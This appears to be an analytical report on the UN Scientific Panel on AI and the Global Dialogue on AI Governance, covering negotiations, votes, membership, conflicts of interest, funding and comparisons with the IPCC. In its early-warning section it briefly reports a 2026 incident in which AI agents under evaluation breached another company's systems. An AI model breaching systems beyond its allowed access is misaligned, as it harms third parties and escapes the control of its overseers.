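States disagreed about whether companies, academics and civil society should join the same discussion as governments, though few wanted to exclude these groups altogether. In April 2024 the EU, the UK, Japan and Australia argued for multistakeholder governance. China also accepted a role for other stakeholders, but wanted member states to drive the Compact's follow-up by consensus. Two months later, Lynch reports, the G77 and China proposed amendments giving governments at the UN a "leading role" in decisions about the internet.

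The G77 applied similar thinking to AI in its March 2025 statement. It proposed that the Dialogue have an intergovernmental track for regulation, voluntary commitments and standard-setting, and a multistakeholder track for technical and ethical questions. The bloc rejected a proposal to describe the two tracks as "connected" and left any links between them to be decided later. It argued that governments have different responsibilities from companies or universities and should lead on policy. This argument is hard to dispute for binding rules, which only governments can adopt, but it is weaker for a forum limited to discussion, where separate tracks would mostly keep officials from hearing people who know the technology.

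The bloc also opposed moving the Dialogue to a different place each year, because this would make it harder for developing countries to take part. It did not want the Dialogue to be a combination of existing UN meetings, although the Compact had placed it "in the margins" of such meetings. It listed policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks among the Dialogue's possible results.

Global Partners Digital took the opposite view on nearly all of this. It wanted one open debate with every kind of participant and no outcome negotiated by states alone. The first revision came close to this by making the Dialogue fully multistakeholder, but in the second the co-facilitators cut stakeholder participation to a single plenary segment.

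### The United States turns against the Panel

The Biden administration argued that new UN bodies on AI were premature and might duplicate existing work, but then let the Compact pass. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US began to argue that the UN should have no role in governing AI.

Despite the change, the US did not vote against the 2025 resolution establishing the Panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the US as the only state to vote against a text that day, but that text concerned cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

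The US's new position was clear by 12 February 2026, when it asked for a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the Panel's 40 members. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

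The American objection applies poorly to the Panel, whose members summarise published research and have no power to regulate. It makes more sense as a worry that governments might later use the Panel's findings to justify common rules that would burden American companies most.

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, because of what it described as his close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

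The speeches largely repeated positions from 2024 and 2025. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and again called for developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the EU and more than a dozen other countries, stressed that the Panel's members served in their personal capacity. The UK urged the members to agree on rules for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish those rules.

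### The vote of November 2026

States continued to argue over the UN's role after agreeing on the Panel's membership. In November 2026 Russia, which had distanced itself from the Compact two years earlier, proposed a draft resolution on AI governance in the Assembly's economic and development committee, the Second Committee. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian uses of AI, and it also addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue.

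The committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. He was appealing to the concern about representation that the G77 had raised in 2024. The US replied that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada,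 speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

Developing countries did not all follow Russia. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, which had helped write the Compact, abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

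## What the agreed text left open, and how far later decisions filled the gaps

The General Assembly filled many of the Compact's gaps in August 2025 with a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution has only twelve operative paragraphs, so the Panel's members and UN officials have had to settle several points in practice.

### Military AI

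The Compact excludes military AI through a phrase in its introduction, far from paragraph 56, which promises the Panel. Someone who read only that paragraph could think the Panel was free to study autonomous weapons.

Governments ruled out that reading in stages. In early June 2025, the second revision of the new resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only recalled that the Compact's commitments apply "in the non-military domain". Later that month, the United Nations' third revision applied the limit to the resolution itself. The fourth, in July, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted that wording. This wording is in the preamble, which does not normally create obligations, but the Panel follows it, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes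 the Panel's whole scope as non-military.

Excluding military AI prevents the panel from examining weapons that select their own targets, software that proposes targets to commanders, and AI used in military intelligence. A mistake in any of these can kill people directly. Governments with large armed forces would probably not have accepted an outside panel without this exclusion.

The exclusion of military AI depends on a system's purpose, which makes it hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A bank, a criminal or an army can use the same model to look for software flaws. The Panel can study the model and its criminal use, but not its military use. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that participants at the Dialogue's first meeting said very little about a forum for keeping AI from endangering peace or security. This is unsurprising, because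 the Dialogue's mandate also excludes military AI.

### Who sits on the Panel and who chose them

The Compact promised "balanced geographic representation" but did not set the number of members or a way to choose them. The 2025 resolution set the number at 40, with three-year terms. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. UN employees are ineligible, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The fourth revision of the draft resolution had limited only affiliation. The adopted text added the nationality limit and an instruction to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments.

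More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel in the autumn of 2025. Guterres said that ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. There were about 65 applicants for each place, so that review probably shaped the Panel more than the Assembly's vote did. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

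The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Nationality is a rough measure of geographic balance. The biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* show that at least seven members work mainly in the United States, including those from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may well know the needs of their home countries, but fewer members work in developing countries than the list of nationalities suggests.

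Four members work for large US technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Another is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank, and a sixth co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI company. The resolution allows at most two members from any one company but does not limit the total from industry. Industry members are worth including because they understand systems that outside researchers can barely examine. But they also help to assess their own employers' products, so the rules on conflicts of interest matter.

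The conflict-of-interest rules became stricter during the negotiations. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, while the third made disclosure compulsory. Under the adopted resolution, candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Members also have the UN status of "experts on mission", which means they promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must stay out of a discussion.

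Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the Panel's first report for including no individual declarations of interest. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They propose that the Panel publish full declarations and set up a similar committee. Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the project, and they say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

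In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are weaker than a job at either company, and published declarations of interest would let outsiders judge how much they matter.

### What the Panel publishes, and when

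The Compact set no schedule for the Panel's assessments. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs whenever the Panel considers them necessary. This restored the annual interval that the Compact's drafters had removed in July 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, had proposed more frequent reporting, with each working group publishing a report, an update six months later, and special reports on urgent topics.

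The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the findings cover seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
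- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI systems can do. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, it may be too late. To show how concentrated resources are, the Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

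Tucker and colleagues criticise the Panel for relying heavily on developers' benchmark scores and similar material for its report's claims about capabilities, even though the Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The criticism is fair, but the Panel had limited alternatives because its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and companies produce much of the research on the most advanced systems. It could still have explained how it allowed for the source of each result.

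They also object that the report shows only consensus, although the Panel describes its task as documenting both agreement and disagreement. The disclaimer says that no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers learn that the members disagreed but not what they disagreed about.

### Early warning

The Panel's FAQ describes the Panel as an "early-warning system", a phrase that does not appear in the 2025 resolution. The Compact's first draft gave the Panel the task of early warning, but the co-facilitators deleted that task in May 2024. The Panel can now give early warnings mainly through thematic briefs.

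The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief on 21 September. The brief assesses an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at one company breached another company's systems. The Panel did not have to wait for its next annual report or ask governments for permission, so the briefs restore its ability to speak up between reports.

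This is less clearly an *early* warning, since the brief came after the incident, though it also considers how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents. Under the 2024 draft, the Panel would have drawn on monitoring by national and regional bodies, which might have told it about problems before they became public. The 2025 resolution has no such arrangement. A company that notices something worrying in its own tests has no duty to tell the Panel, so the Panel may not find out until the problem is public.

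Thematic briefs are quicker to publish, but Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, notes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that they receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel released the September brief in an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York. This is reasonable for a warning, because careful review might delay it too long, but a serious error in a brief would damage the Panel's credibility.

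### Procedure, staff and money

The Compact has no rules on how the Panel should reach its conclusions, and the 2025 resolution adds few. The resolution provides for two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one, and allows up to three vice-chairs. It also lets the Panel set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as the first co-chairs.

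Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules they will apply, including how to review drafts and what happens when members disagree. Leaving these rules to the Panel protects it from government interference but makes outsiders dependent on what it chooses to publish. According to Tucker and colleagues, the preliminary report does not explain how members decided on its content where they had no consensus.

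Governments also left the secretariat loosely defined. The Secretary-General is to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system. Oweke says governments deliberately avoided giving the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. In practice, the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle its fundraising, logistics and communications. Staff from other UN bodies, including ITU and UNESCO, served as rapporteurs for the first report.

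The secretariat arrangements give the science some protection from UN influence. Three people from United Nations University, the UN's research institution, helped to draft and edit the report, and they answer to the Panel on the report's content. The secretariat may give "substantive support" only when the Panel requests it. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation, because the digital office has its own policy mandate.

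"Within existing resources" means that the Assembly provided no new money. The resolution instead encourages voluntary contributions from governments, companies, foundations and others, and requires that these be public. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them, but it gives no amounts or conditions. Naming the donors may technically meet the requirement, but readers cannot tell how much of the work each one paid for. A panel that depends on a few donors is also easy to weaken, because any of them can stop paying.

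### The Panel and the first Dialogue

The adopted Compact did not link the Panel to the Dialogue, but the 2025 resolution requires the Panel to present its annual report there. The resolution also sets the Dialogue's format, which the Compact had left open. The Dialogue is to meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York.

The Panel and the Dialogue are so far only weakly linked. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel published its report. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel one hour on the first morning. The Panel's website has the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Many delegations therefore had less than a week to read a long technical document, possibly in a foreign language.

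Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that more than 60 ministers came. It puts total attendance at over 3,000, while EJIL: Talk! puts it at more than 4,200.

The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it does not commit them to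 anything.

The point about convergence on human rights looks optimistic. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of the G77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on international human rights law. A government can support human rights without mentioning them in a short speech, but the omission by such a large bloc makes convergence hard to see. EJIL: Talk! is more hopeful about real commitments on access to AI technology, which fits what the G77 has wanted since 2024.

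### No duty to supply information or to act

The 2025 resolution did not address the Panel's lack of access to company information. It encourages companies to help fund the Panel but does not ask them to share data with it. The Assembly could not have forced companies to share data, but it could have invited them to cooperate, as the Advisory Body had suggested in 2023.

The Panel cannot inspect a company's AI models or check the company's account of its own tests unless the company agrees. This matters most for countries that lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, because they most need the Panel's work. According to the Panel's own report, most countries are in this position, and the institutions that could assess these models independently are only beginning to develop. The Panel can still tell these countries what researchers have published.

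States also have no duty to act on the Panel's findings, reply to its reports or explain why they have ignored them. The resolution does encourage UN agencies to consider the Panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity.

Governments came closest to requiring a political response when they negotiated what the Dialogue would produce. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, the third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the fourth replaced it with a negotiated declaration. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. These consultations will draw on summaries of the Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but the clause does not mention the Panel's reports.

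### Compared with the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have much more control over the IPCC than over the Panel. They approve the IPCC's summaries, review its drafts and help decide what it studies, and a plenary of all member governments sets its rules. No government approves the Panel's reports. The Panel's co-chairs may brief the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", but the Panel can ignore those views. According to the September press release, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

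A yearly report on AI leaves no time for governments to approve the text line by line. This makes them somewhat less committed to the findings, since any government can say it never agreed to them. Governments still have some indirect control because they appoint the Panel's members every three years, can change its mandate, and make up three of the four donors named in the preliminary report.

The International AI Safety Report is more similar to the Panel. The UK government led 28 countries and the EU in launching it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, when it was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Bengio chairs it too. The report synthesises evidence on the safety of general-purpose AI, with an expert panel representing 30 countries, the EU and the UN (Bengio, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*).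 According to the UK government, its first edition also gave an account of where experts disagreed, something critics found missing from the Panel's report.

The Panel's FAQ says the Panel does not duplicate other work and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That description doesn't fit the Safety Report, which has had more than one edition. Both assessments summarise published research for governments, and they overlap on the capabilities and dangers of the most advanced systems. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel gave this subject more prominence than the everyday harms of existing AI.

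The two reports overlap much less elsewhere. The Panel's remit includes AI's benefits, and its report covers farming, schools, languages and jobs, which are outside or at the edge of a report on safety. The Panel also answers to an assembly of 193 states, so countries that had no part in the Bletchley process can expect its work to serve them too. It would be sensible for the Panel to rely on the Safety Report for the technical risks and spend its limited time on the rest, as the Compact's instruction to draw on existing initiatives implies. Agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation, because they have the same chair and draw on much of the same research.

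### The high-level review

The Assembly will review the Compact during its eighty-second session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Under the 2025 resolution, it may then decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. Governments could then raise any of the gaps described above again, including the military exclusion and the absence of government approval. Those that wanted more control over the Panel in 2025 will have another chance to ask for it, as will those that want stricter disclosure or a regular budget.

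They will have little experience to judge by. The second Dialogue, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due for that meeting. When the review session opens four months later, the Panel will probably have published one preliminary report, one full report and a few briefs. The co-chairs will have little time after the Dialogue, because their consultations on common understandings are also meant to feed into the review.

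The resolution sets no expiry date, so the Panel would probably continue if the Assembly made no decision. But its members' terms end in February 2029, and the Assembly would then have to appoint 40 people again.
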